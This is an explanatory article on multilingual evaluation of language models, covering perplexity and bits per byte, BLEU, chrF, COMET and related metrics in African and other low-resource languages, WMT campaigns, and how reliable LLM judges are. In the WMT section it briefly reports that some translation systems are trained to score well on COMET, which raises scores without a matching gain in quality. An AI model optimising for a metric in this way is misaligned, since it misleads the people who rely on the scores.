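Perplexity depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model gives a four-letter English word a probability of 1/16. If the word is a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the tokenizer cuts it into four tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, even though the probability of the whole word is still 1/16.

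Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it:

bits per byte = −(1/number of bytes) × (log₂ p₁ + … + log₂ pₙ)

The English word is four bytes long, and the logarithms sum to −4 however the tokenizer splits it, so the result is always 1. This is a sound way to compare models with different tokenizers when they are tested on the same text in one language.

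A related problem arises between languages, because the same content can take different numbers of bytes in different scripts. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024) named this disparity the byte premium. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) cites them as reporting that a Khmer character typically takes three bytes in the standard encoding, compared with one for a Latin letter. The last row below assumes a four-character Khmer word that the model predicts exactly as well as the English one.

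| Word | Tokens | Probability of each token | Perplexity | Bytes | Bits per byte | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, uncut | 1 | 1/16 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| English, cut into letters | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Khmer, cut into characters | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 12 | 0.33 | 4 |

The Khmer score looks three times better because it is divided by three times as many bytes. The byte count depends on the number of characters as well as the bytes in each. Chinese characters also take three bytes each, but Chinese needs so few of them that its texts can have fewer bytes than English ones, in which case its score looks worse.

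*Apples to Apples?* measured these effects with 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training texts were translations of one another, and so were the test texts. The Spearman correlation between perplexity and the number of tokens was −0.93, so models whose tokenizers split the text into more tokens tended to get better scores. The correlation between bits per byte and the number of bytes was −0.94.

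The same distortions appear in BLOOM, a large multilingual model. Among Arabic, English, Russian and Chinese, BLOOM had its best perplexity in Russian, although its training data contained little Russian. Its tokenizer had split Russian text into many small pieces. Measured in bits per byte, BLOOM did worst in Chinese, although Chinese had the second-largest share of the training data.

*Apples to Apples?* recommends taking sentences with the same meaning in each language and comparing the total score, as in the last column of the table, without dividing it by length. This total had no significant correlation with the number of tokens, bytes or characters, and for BLOOM it ranked the languages in line with their shares of the training data. With only ten languages, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation with bytes or characters.

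The total also requires good translations, which many low-resource languages lack, and it assumes that a sentence and its translation carry the same amount of information. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (2026) objects that the meaning of the comparison is unclear if rewording a German text can move its score from above the English score to below it. *Apples to Apples?* repeated that kind of experiment with two independent German translations, and English stayed ahead of both when measured by the total. The order was unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and became stable at around 500. Nobody has shown that this holds for languages less alike than English and German.

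The choice of text became a public issue in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that all leading developers limit AI capability based partly on perplexity. OpenAI's figures come from internal computer code that it kept out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with a curve for Anthropic's models. Each company measures on its own code, so Kaplan considers only the slopes of the curves comparable, according to the Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Comparing slopes still assumes that a given drop in loss represents the same progress on both sets of code.

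Neither company's figures measure how well a model predicts Khmer or Hausa. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) had already argued against assuming that perplexity on one kind of text holds for others, but the 546 kinds in the benchmark they built were all English or code.

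## Scoring translations and summaries: word overlap and learned metrics

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text. To judge a translation or summary that a model has written, researchers usually compare it with a reference text. Older metrics count the words or letters that the two texts share. Newer ones use neural networks to compare meanings, and some of these networks are trained on human ratings.

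### Counting shared words and letters

BLEU, introduced in 2002, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram that occurs once in the reference can match only once, so a system gains nothing by repeating a common word.

BLEU = BP × exp(¼ × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄))

BP is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output has more words than the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the output. Without it, a system could score well by translating only the few words it was sure of. Researchers usually multiply the final score by 100.

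The metric chrF, from 2015, counts runs of one to six characters and ignores spaces. P is the share of the output's runs that occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output, each averaged over the six lengths.

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

This formula gives R more weight than P, so leaving something out lowers the score more than adding something does. A variant called chrF++ also counts single words and pairs of words.

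A Polish example shows the difference between the two approaches. The English sentence "I was very tired yesterday" doesn't show whether the speaker is a man or a woman, but the Polish endings do. Suppose the reference is what a man would say, "Wczoraj byłem bardzo zmęczony", and a system writes what a woman would say, "Wczoraj byłam bardzo zmęczona", which is an equally correct translation.

Only two of the four words match, and none of the word pairs do. Since p₂ is zero, plain BLEU is zero. The software that WMT uses replaces zero counts with small values, which raises the score to 19. Most of the characters match, however:

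| Length of run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that match | 24 of 26 | 22 of 25 | 20 of 24 | 18 of 23 | 16 of 22 | 14 of 21 |

The two sentences have the same number of letters, so P and R are equal. Both are 0.80, and chrF is 80 out of 100.

Now suppose another system writes "Wczoraj byłem bardzo zmartwiony", which means "I was very worried yesterday".

| Output | Correct? | Matching words | BLEU | chrF |
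|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wczoraj byłam bardzo zmęczona | Yes | 2 of 4 | 19 | 80 |
| Wczoraj byłem bardzo zmartwiony | No | 3 of 4 | 59 | 77 |

BLEU scores the wrong translation much higher than the correct one. Character matching scores the correct one higher, but only by three points, because it can't distinguish a harmless change of word ending from a change of meaning.

BLEU's weakness looks worse on a single sentence than on a whole test set. Over a test set, BLEU adds up the counts from all the sentences before calculating the score, and unlucky mismatches affect all systems to some extent. Mismatches do more harm when one system regularly uses different word forms from the translator's.

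Character matching can also understate serious errors. Adjovi and colleagues point out that Fongbe has words for "harvest", "build" and "neck" that differ only in tone, which the standard spelling marks with accents. One wrong accent can therefore change the meaning of a sentence but reduce the number of matches only slightly.

ROUGE scores a summary by matching its words against a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

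### How COMET produces a score

Learned metrics start from an encoder, a neural network trained on a large amount of text, often in many languages. The encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the token is used in context. Words with similar meanings should receive similar vectors.

BERTScore uses these vectors directly. It pairs each token in the output with the most similar token in the reference and averages the similarities. It then does the same starting from the reference and combines the two averages. It can therefore give credit for a synonym where BLEU would not. YiSi-1 is a similar metric that gives rarer words more weight. Neither metric requires human ratings.

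COMET adds a second stage of training. The widely used version from 2022, COMET-22, works as follows:

1. An encoder called XLM-RoBERTa reads the source sentence, the output and the reference separately.
2. COMET combines the token vectors of each text into a single vector.
3. A smaller network takes the three vectors together and produces one number, the predicted rating.
4. During training, a program compares each prediction ŷ with the human rating y and adjusts the networks to reduce the average squared error, (1/N) × Σ(ŷ − y)².

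According to Lavie and colleagues, the human ratings used to train COMET-22 came from WMT contests between 2017 and 2019 and one other collection. COMETKiwi is a related metric that works without a reference translation. MetricX, Google's series of learned metrics, also learns from human ratings but starts from different language models.

COMET thus depends on which languages appear in two sets of training data. The encoder must have been trained on enough text in a language to produce useful vectors for its sentences. The second network must also have learned from human ratings what people count as a bad translation. If none of those ratings cover the language, the network can only apply what it learned from errors in other languages.

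How developers prepare the ratings also affects whether scores are comparable between languages. Some raters are stricter than others, so developers often convert each rating to a z-score by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. Suppose raters give translations into one language an average of 85 and translations into another an average of 45, both with a standard deviation of 15. A translation rated 70 in the first language then gets a lower z-score (−1) than a worse translation rated 60 in the second (+1).

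*SSA-COMET* describes this step in the training of its metric. Raters had scored translations into Kikuyu and Wolof much lower than translations into Zulu, but because each rater worked on only one language pair, the conversion removed these differences in average quality. The metric may rank systems well within Kikuyu, but the same score in Kikuyu and Zulu doesn't represent the same quality.

### Ten African languages

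*SSA-COMET* also provides the largest test of translation metrics for African languages. The researchers collected news sentences and had about six systems translate them into each language. For each of 13 language pairs, two native speakers marked errors and rated from 0 to 100 how much of the meaning survived. Professional translators wrote the references without machine translation. The dataset, SSA-MTE, contains the 63,000 ratings.

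The researchers first checked whether the two raters agreed on 300 translations that both had scored. They included a language in the test only if the Spearman and Pearson correlations between the raters were above 0.4 and a third measure of agreement was above 0.5. Zulu and Igbo fell far short, with Spearman correlations of 0.107 and 0.253, and Lingala narrowly missed. The test therefore provides no evidence of how well any metric works for Zulu or Igbo.

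The Zulu and Igbo raters had passed the same entrance test as the other raters, which required them to agree with each other on more than 80% of items. Part of the problem in Zulu may be that the translations were fairly good, because when most translations deserve a high rating, small differences in taste decide their order. In Kikuyu, where the translations were much worse, the raters' correlation was 0.776.

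The researchers suspected instead that one rater in each pair was less reliable. They trained a metric on eight language pairs whose raters had agreed well, used it to score the Zulu and Igbo translations, and kept only the ratings from whichever rater agreed better with the metric. This is a weak basis for choosing between two native speakers, because the eight pairs included neither Zulu nor Igbo.

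Nine languages passed the check with enough data for training and testing. The researchers added Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, for testing only. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with the human ratings.

| Language | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET-22 | MetricX-24 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SSA-COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.352 | 0.441 | 0.548 | 0.659 | 0.605 | 0.629 |
| Hausa | 0.312 | 0.402 | 0.405 | 0.495 | 0.471 | 0.502 |
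| Kikuyu | 0.505 | 0.599 | 0.263 | 0.622 | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.392 | 0.459 | 0.335 | 0.620 | 0.528 | 0.602 |
| Luo | 0.465 | 0.612 | 0.361 | 0.543 | 0.782 | 0.773 |
| Twi | 0.364 | 0.502 | 0.328 | 0.637 | 0.710 | 0.700 |
| Yorùbá | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.349 | 0.455 | 0.524 | 0.558 |
| Ewe | 0.311 | 0.426 | 0.330 | 0.581 | 0.658 | 0.670 |
| Wolof | 0.476 | 0.572 | 0.304 | 0.560 | 0.750 | 0.732 |
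| Emakhuwa | 0.181 | 0.414 | 0.198 | 0.378 | 0.487 | 0.327 |
| Average | 0.374 | 0.486 | 0.342 | 0.555 | 0.625 | 0.626 |

COMET-22 has the lowest average, below BLEU. It clearly beats chrF++ only in Amharic and is level with it in Hausa. Of the ten languages, only these two are among the 100 that COMET-22's encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, was trained on. In the other eight, COMET-22 trails chrF++ by between 0.09 and 0.34. Ten languages are a small sample, but this is the pattern to expect if COMET-22's performance depends on which languages its encoder was trained on.

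The comparison somewhat overstates how well chrF++ agrees with human ratings. To exclude careless ratings, the researchers removed translations that people placed in the top fifth and chrF placed in the bottom fifth, or the reverse. In some of these cases, the rater must have been right and chrF wrong. If scores were normally distributed, this step would raise a true correlation of 0.40 to about 0.46. The average gap between chrF++ and COMET-22 is 0.144, so the filter probably explains only part of it.

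Earlier versions of the African metrics help to separate a metric's dependence on its encoder from its dependence on human ratings. AfriCOMET has the same design as COMET, but its encoder had extra training on African languages. AfriCOMET was then trained on ratings of translations in non-African languages.

| Metric | Languages the encoder focused on | African ratings in training | Average correlation |
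|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 100 worldwide | None | 0.342 |
| AfriCOMET 1.0 | 20 African | None | 0.496 |
| AfriCOMET 1.1 | 76 common in Africa | None | 0.538 |
| SSA-COMET | The same 76 | About 50,000 | 0.626 |

(The AfriCOMET and SSA-COMET rows use the versions trained on several combinations of source, output and reference at once.)

Most of the improvement appears to come from a better encoder. The first two metrics also differ in other ways, so the 0.154 difference between them doesn't measure the encoder's effect alone. The last two share an encoder and a training method, and the African ratings add 0.088.

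Both were missing for Emakhuwa, since the encoder behind SSA-COMET wasn't trained on the language and the metric's training data had no Emakhuwa ratings. SSA-COMET's correlation fell to 0.327, below chrF++'s 0.414. Noisy ratings probably didn't cause the drop, because the two Emakhuwa raters agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.580. The researchers attribute the drop to the encoder, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the missing ratings.

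Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model used as a judge, did best in Emakhuwa. It also had help from local raters, who had scored the five example translations in each prompt. Without such examples, the average for another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell from 0.583 to 0.470.

A metric that does well on SSA-MTE may do worse on other texts in the same language. On AfriMTE, an older test set of sentences from Wikipedia, SSA-COMET's average correlation was 0.507, against 0.505 for AfriCOMET 1.1. In Twi, SSA-COMET's correlation fell from 0.700 on SSA-MTE's news sentences to 0.194 on AfriMTE. AfriMTE has only 100 to 200 examples per language pair, which makes its figures less certain, and all of them come from a single translation system, so the translations may vary less in quality. Still, someone who had read only the news result would be too confident in SSA-COMET's scores for a Twi encyclopedia.

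### Hausa and Fongbe

Hausa and Fongbe make a useful comparison because XLM-RoBERTa was trained on Hausa but not Fongbe. Adjovi and colleagues had four systems translate English into both languages. The automatic scores below cover 2,500 sentences, and the human scores, on a 1-to-5 scale, cover 50.

| System | Fongbe: human | Fongbe: BLEU | Fongbe: COMET | Hausa: human | Hausa: BLEU | Hausa: COMET |
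|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.20 | 7.18 | 0.356 | 3.37 | 13.51 | 0.584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.03 | 4.97 | 0.365 | 4.19 | 15.75 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.05 | 1.87 | 0.375 | 4.46 | 14.19 | 0.587 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 0.53 | 0.432 | – | 2.20 | 0.450 |

In Hausa, COMET and BLEU rank the four systems identically, whereas in Fongbe their rankings are exact opposites.

Qwen's automatic scores were so low that the researchers didn't ask people to rate it. So the conclusion that the system with the highest COMET score was actually the worst is based only on BLEU and similar metrics. That conclusion is probably correct, given Qwen's BLEU score of 0.53, but no Fongbe speaker has confirmed it.

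Adjovi and colleagues report a perfect correlation between BLEU and human judgment in Fongbe and a correlation of 0.5 in Hausa, but their published rankings give 0.5 in Fongbe too. BLEU ranks Claude second in Fongbe, while the raters ranked GPT-4o Mini second, by a margin of 0.02 points. With only three systems, one such swap lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The same calculation gives −0.5 for COMET in Fongbe.

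Even when the automatic metrics agreed with each other, they did not always match human judgment. In Hausa, every metric ranked Claude first, but human raters gave GPT-4o Mini 59% of their votes for best system and Claude 28%.

To explain the failures, the researchers measured how similar XLM-RoBERTa's vectors were for different texts in the same language. The average similarity was 0.996 in Fongbe and 0.995 in Hausa, where 1 means identical. They recommend this check before using such metrics in a new language. But COMET's ranking was sensible in Hausa and not in Fongbe, and the check would have counted against using it in both.

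The study had few raters, who seldom write Fongbe, and it relied on poor reference translations from the web. COMET also uses these references, so their quality may have caused part of its failure. The study is a good reason to distrust COMET in Fongbe but only weak evidence that BLEU is reliable there.

### Summaries in eight languages

Summaries are harder to score by overlap than translations, because two good summaries of the same article can include different facts. *Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) compared metrics in eight languages, two for each of four ways of building words. Words in Chinese and Yorùbá rarely change form. Japanese and Turkish add a series of endings, each with its own meaning. In Spanish and Ukrainian a single ending can carry several meanings, and Arabic and Hebrew merge even more into each word.

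GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both now long out of date, each summarised about 400 news articles per language. The researchers then damaged a third of the summaries to widen the range of quality, for example by replacing words with their dictionary forms or swapping names. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 4 for coherence (whether it was grammatical and readable) and for completeness. The table gives Pearson correlations with the coherence ratings.

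| Metric | Chinese, Yorùbá | Japanese, Turkish | Spanish, Ukrainian | Arabic, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.25 |
| BLEU | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.30 |
| chrF | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.46 |
| BERTScore, multilingual | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| COMET | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

In Arabic and Hebrew, summaries with higher ROUGE, BLEU or chrF scores tended to be worse. Mondshine and colleagues attribute this to the languages' complex word forms. That could explain a correlation near zero, but it doesn't explain a negative one, or why chrF, which gives partial credit when only a word's ending differs, did worst.

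Pooling the two languages may partly explain the negative correlation. Raters gave Hebrew summaries an average of 3.8 for coherence and Arabic ones 2.6. If the Arabic summaries shared more text with their references, the pooled correlation could be negative even if it was positive within each language. The damage may also have contributed, since a dictionary form can be ungrammatical and still share many letters with the reference. However, an earlier study of Hebrew alone, which Mondshine and colleagues cite, also found negative correlations for ROUGE.

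When the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form before calculating BLEU, the correlation for Arabic and Hebrew rose from −0.30 to 0.30 for coherence and from −0.10 to 0.40 for completeness. This requires a program that finds dictionary forms, which many low-resource languages lack.

COMET did best in Arabic and Hebrew even though its developers had trained it on translations. For coherence it did worse than ROUGE-1 in the first two groups, but for completeness it did better in all four. None of these correlations is high. A correlation of 0.35 means the metric accounts for about 12% of the variation in the ratings (0.35² ≈ 0.12), which is far too little to justify accepting or rejecting a single summary based on its score. The Japanese results are especially uncertain because only one person rated those summaries.

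Mondshine and colleagues' results also limit what can be concluded from the African translation test. In that test, chrF++ was the best non-neural metric, but Mondshine and colleagues found that plain chrF was the worst metric for two languages.

### The WMT campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The annual WMT contests are the main source of human ratings for translation metrics. In 2025 the organisers collected ratings for about half of the contest's 30 language pairs, including English to Bhojpuri and English to Maasai. The ratings for these two pairs showed failures that automatic scores had missed.

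References for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, were not ready in time, so the organisers tested only metrics that can work without them. They report results for Maasai and Italian as a single average. One metric was deliberately given only the translation, without the source or a reference, so it could not check whether the translation was faithful. It scored 0.593 at ranking systems, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. COMETKiwi (0.517) and MetricX-25 (0.583) scored lower. Large language models did better, with GPT-4.1 scoring 0.725.

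Some systems produced a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. These systems reached the human raters because the automatic screening had found no serious problems with them.

Lavie and colleagues then tested how well each metric detected translations that people had rated below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a metric flags most of these translations and few others.

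| Rater or metric | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|
| A second human rater | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 61% | 73% |
| COMETKiwi | 58% | 55% |
| chrF | 36% | 17% |
| COMET-22 | 30% | 42% |
| A metric that read only the source | 18% | 8% |

These figures overstate how well the metrics would work in practice, because the researchers used the human ratings to choose the best alarm threshold for each metric. A developer with no ratings in Bhojpuri would have to guess the threshold.

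Across the 14 language pairs with reference translations, the older metrics did surprisingly well. At ranking systems, chrF scored 0.789 and COMET-22 scored 0.709, although most of these languages have plenty of text. Most of the gap is due to which systems were included. Some developers train their translation systems to score well on COMET or similar metrics, which raises the scores without a matching rise in quality. When the organisers left out systems likely to have been trained this way, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and chrF barely changed, at 0.786. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* had warned that its automatic scores may have a related bias, favouring systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose among them.

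The 2025 results also suggest how large a score difference must be to matter. A BLEU difference of about 0.9 points was usually statistically significant, but the difference had to reach 3.0 points for there to be an 80% chance that people's ratings would also differ significantly. For chrF, the two figures are 0.66 and 2.8. These figures combine data from all 14 language pairs, so the threshold for any one language could be quite different.

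Errors in references are a problem for major languages too. WMT had people rate the human references alongside the machine translations, without assuming the references were correct. For English to Chinese, the reference ranked between 11th and 13th of 19 entries, and for English to Russian, between 9th and 11th. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs with weak references to pairs where the reference ranked first. With weak references, the average correlation was 0.15 lower for both BLEU and chrF, but only 0.04 lower for COMET-22. Several language models that worked without references did better on the pairs with weak references. The two groups contain different languages, so reference quality may not be the only cause.

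The organisers of the 2026 contest now have people correct machine translations to make the references, rather than translate from scratch. A corrected translation tends to keep the wording of the system that produced it, so BLEU and chrF may favour that system and others with similar wording.

For 2026, WMT expanded its test of metrics to 21 language pairs. The new target languages include Northern Sámi, spoken in the far north of Europe, and two small languages of Italy, Ladin and Ligurian. The Northern Sámi pair was one of eight that the organisers asked entrants to prioritise if they couldn't process every pair. The organisers dropped English to Korean because they couldn't obtain human ratings, and English to Japanese because they feared they wouldn't be able to obtain them. Korean and Japanese both have abundant text, so metrics can go unvalidated for high-resource languages too.

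*Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models, cites the findings under the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". If true, that would be good news for research groups with small budgets. For a Northern Sámi publisher, though, the result for its own language pair matters more than the overall result, since a metric can do well across 21 pairs and still fail in one.

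### Learned metrics in languages without ratings

Some learned metrics work in languages without human ratings, as COMET and MetricX did in Esperanto. But the training text of XLM-RoBERTa, COMET's encoder, includes Esperanto, and most Esperanto words come from European languages that the encoder handles well. Fongbe and Emakhuwa have no human ratings and are also missing from the encoder's training text.

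The evidence from Indian languages is weaker, because the perfect rankings there seem to be based on only three systems. XLM-RoBERTa's training text also covers most of the large Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. Good results in those languages would be little evidence of good results in Bhojpuri, which the training text doesn't cover.

MetricX-24 is stronger evidence that not every learned metric performs as poorly as COMET-22. Without any training on the SSA-MTE ratings, it reached an average correlation of 0.555 in the ten African languages, well above chrF++'s 0.486, and it was the best of all the metrics in Amharic and Kinyarwanda. But it did worse than chrF++ in Luo, Wolof and Emakhuwa, and it relied heavily on good references. Without them, its correlation dropped from 0.543 to 0.329 in Luo and from 0.560 to 0.291 in Wolof.

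## Language models as judges of other models' output

BLEU and COMET are of little use for texts that have no single right answer, such as health advice or one side of a conversation. Developers increasingly use a large language model, called an LLM judge, to grade such texts. LLM judges can also grade translations. On African languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the best metric trained for those languages.

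### How an LLM judge works

A judge receives a prompt and the text to grade. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) describes the usual parts of the prompt: the judge's role, the grading criteria (called a rubric) and the reply format. The prompt can also include a reference answer. In rubric scoring, the judge scores one answer on a scale, such as 1 to 5, or accepts or rejects it. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

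Pairwise comparison needs many more calls to the judge than scoring each answer separately, since 15 models form 105 pairs for every question. The order of the two answers can also affect the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers, and it reached the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. They therefore ran each comparison in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties.

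Model judges spread partly because they are cheap. For *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) paid raters in India 10 rupees (about 12 US cents) for each judgment, which took around five minutes. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) put the cost of GPT-6.1, a recent OpenAI model, at $0.82 to $5.01 per thousand judgments.

The other reason is that Zheng and colleagues found high agreement between GPT-4 and people in English. Six chatbots answered 80 questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties, which include cases where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. With ties counted, agreement was 66% for GPT-4 and 63% between people, and random voting would give 33%. Agreement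 was much higher when one chatbot was clearly better than the other.

### How often researchers check the judge

Doğruöz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, searched the ACL Anthology as it stood in November 2025. Of 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, 33 used them as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of these, the researchers compared the judge's output with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language. In 2 others they tested only whether the judge was consistent, and in the remaining 8 they did not check the judge.

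Checking a judge in one language may be weak evidence of how well it works in others. One group built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared its judgments with people's only in English, where human ratings already existed. Doğruöz and colleagues point out that English is the language where such a check is least needed.

Three of the eight papers with no check on the judge model covered low-resource languages. In the Nepali study, the researchers relied on earlier work about how many languages GPT-4o covers. In a study of 18 languages, including Telugu and Yorùbá, the researchers treated the judge's own preferences as the right answers. In the third study, three judge models scored answers in Yorùbá, but no humans evaluated the same answers.

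The survey probably missed some papers. It searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "multilingual" and "low-resource", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only Hausa.

### Agreement with people

*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of language models as judges outside English. It compared GPT-4's judgments with more than 20,000 human ones on summaries, continuations and short documents in nine languages, including English. Three people rated each text, mostly on scales from 0 to 2.

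GPT-4 gave most texts the top score, even when the human raters disagreed or scored the text lower. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, raters disagreed on 26% of the texts, and GPT-4 almost never gave these a 0 or a 1. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's agreement with the majority of raters was 0.97 in English but only 0.78 in Japanese, where the raters' agreement with one another was 0.91.

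All nine languages belong to the two best-resourced classes in Joshi and colleagues' scheme, so the results can't show how well GPT-4 would judge text in a low-resource language such as Hausa. Most of the texts were also good, and Hada and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that tends to give high scores would agree with people on such texts even if it couldn't assess them.

Fleiss' kappa, written κ, corrects for this kind of accidental agreement. Suppose several raters each accept 90% of answers, choosing at random. Two of them will still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the answers. Kappa measures how far actual agreement exceeds that level:

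κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the answers. Pₑ, the agreement expected by chance, is the sum of the squared shares of each verdict. If P in the example were 0.91, κ would be (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. κ is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

Watts and colleagues used kappa in a study of 10 Indian languages and 30 models. For each language, native speakers wrote five questions on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. Three people and GPT-4 then judged about 30,000 items, some by pairwise comparison and some by rubric scoring.

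| Questions | Pairwise: people with people | Pairwise: GPT-4 with people | Scoring: people with people | Scoring: GPT-4 with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Culture | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

When comparing two answers, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other, but it did less well when scoring a single answer. Its agreement with people on scores was lowest in Bengali and Odia, although people agreed with each other about equally well in every language. The gap between GPT-4's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other was wider on cultural questions.

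GPT-4 also overlooked invented facts. When people had found such errors in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people. It did better at ranking whole models, perhaps because some errors cancel out in the averages. The average Kendall's τ between its ranking and the human one was 0.76 with pairwise comparison and 0.65 with scoring, where it ranged from 0.43 in Bengali to 0.91 in Telugu.

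### Agreement across languages

Fu and Liu tested whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages. They used five datasets of parallel texts, covering 25 languages, and five judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They treated each language as a separate rater, so kappa measures a judge's consistency between languages, not its agreement with people.

The paper reports an average kappa of about 0.3, but its published results average 0.24 for accepting or rejecting answers and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor one trained specifically for many languages did reliably better.

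These kappa values make the judges look more erratic than they were, because every answer in the test was correct. A perfect judge would accept them all, which would leave kappa undefined (zero divided by zero). When a judge accepts nearly everything, the agreement expected by chance is so high that a few stray rejections bring kappa close to zero. The agreement figures below are calculated from the published acceptance rates and kappas.

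| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | Agreement between two languages | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a passage | 97.7% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 79.3% | 54.8% | 0.54 |

GPT-4o is far more consistent than GPT-3.5 by kappa, but GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in two languages much more often and was right much more often. Raw agreement has the opposite weakness of making judges look too consistent when one verdict dominates, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which recommends reporting both measures.

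Worryingly, GPT-4o rejected a third of the human-written summaries, and Llama 3.3 rejected almost half of the reference translations. The test contained no wrong answers, so it could not measure how often a judge accepts one.

### Tests of newer judges

In November 2026, Liu, Fu and a colleague repeated part of Fu and Liu's earlier work, this time with wrong answers included. They paired each of 311 multiple-choice questions in 23 languages with its correct answer and one wrong answer, and the judge had to accept or reject each answer. As judges, they tested GPT-6.1, the smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B, and Jev, a cheap model that outputs only the probability of each verdict.

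GPT-6.1 reached a kappa of 0.95, against 0.81 for Jev and 0.63 for Qwen. Its verdicts in other languages matched its English verdicts 97.8% of the time. Part of the rise in kappa since 2025 comes from the new test design, because half the answers were wrong and chance agreement was only about 50%. If all the answers had been correct and the judge had accepted 96% of them, the same 97.8% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.7, still well above any value from 2025. But the new test covers only multiple-choice answers, so it doesn't measure whether judges are now consistent on translations, summaries or dialogue.

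GPT-6.1 did much worse at rating quality. On chatbot responses in 47 language varieties, the Spearman correlation between its scores and human ratings was 0.30. In 72% of comparisons, it picked the response that people rated higher, where guessing would give 50%. On summaries in ten languages, the correlation was 0.63. The chatbot response ratings came from individual people, whose disagreements would lower the correlation of even an excellent judge. GPT-6.1 also ran with little reasoning and gave no explanations, though Fu and Liu found that asking for an explanation makes verdicts more consistent.

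In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) retested the findings of Watts and colleagues. They took 1,182 answers in eight of the Indian languages, along with the original human ratings, and had five judges, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, score the answers. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | People with people | Judges with judges | Judges with people |
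|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds right to a native speaker | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Free of invented facts | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Does what the question asked | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, judges agreed with people only 58% to 66% as well as people agreed with each other. On the third, which is easier to verify, they agreed 88% as well. These newer judges therefore still have the weakness in rubric scoring that Watts and colleagues found, mainly on subjective criteria.

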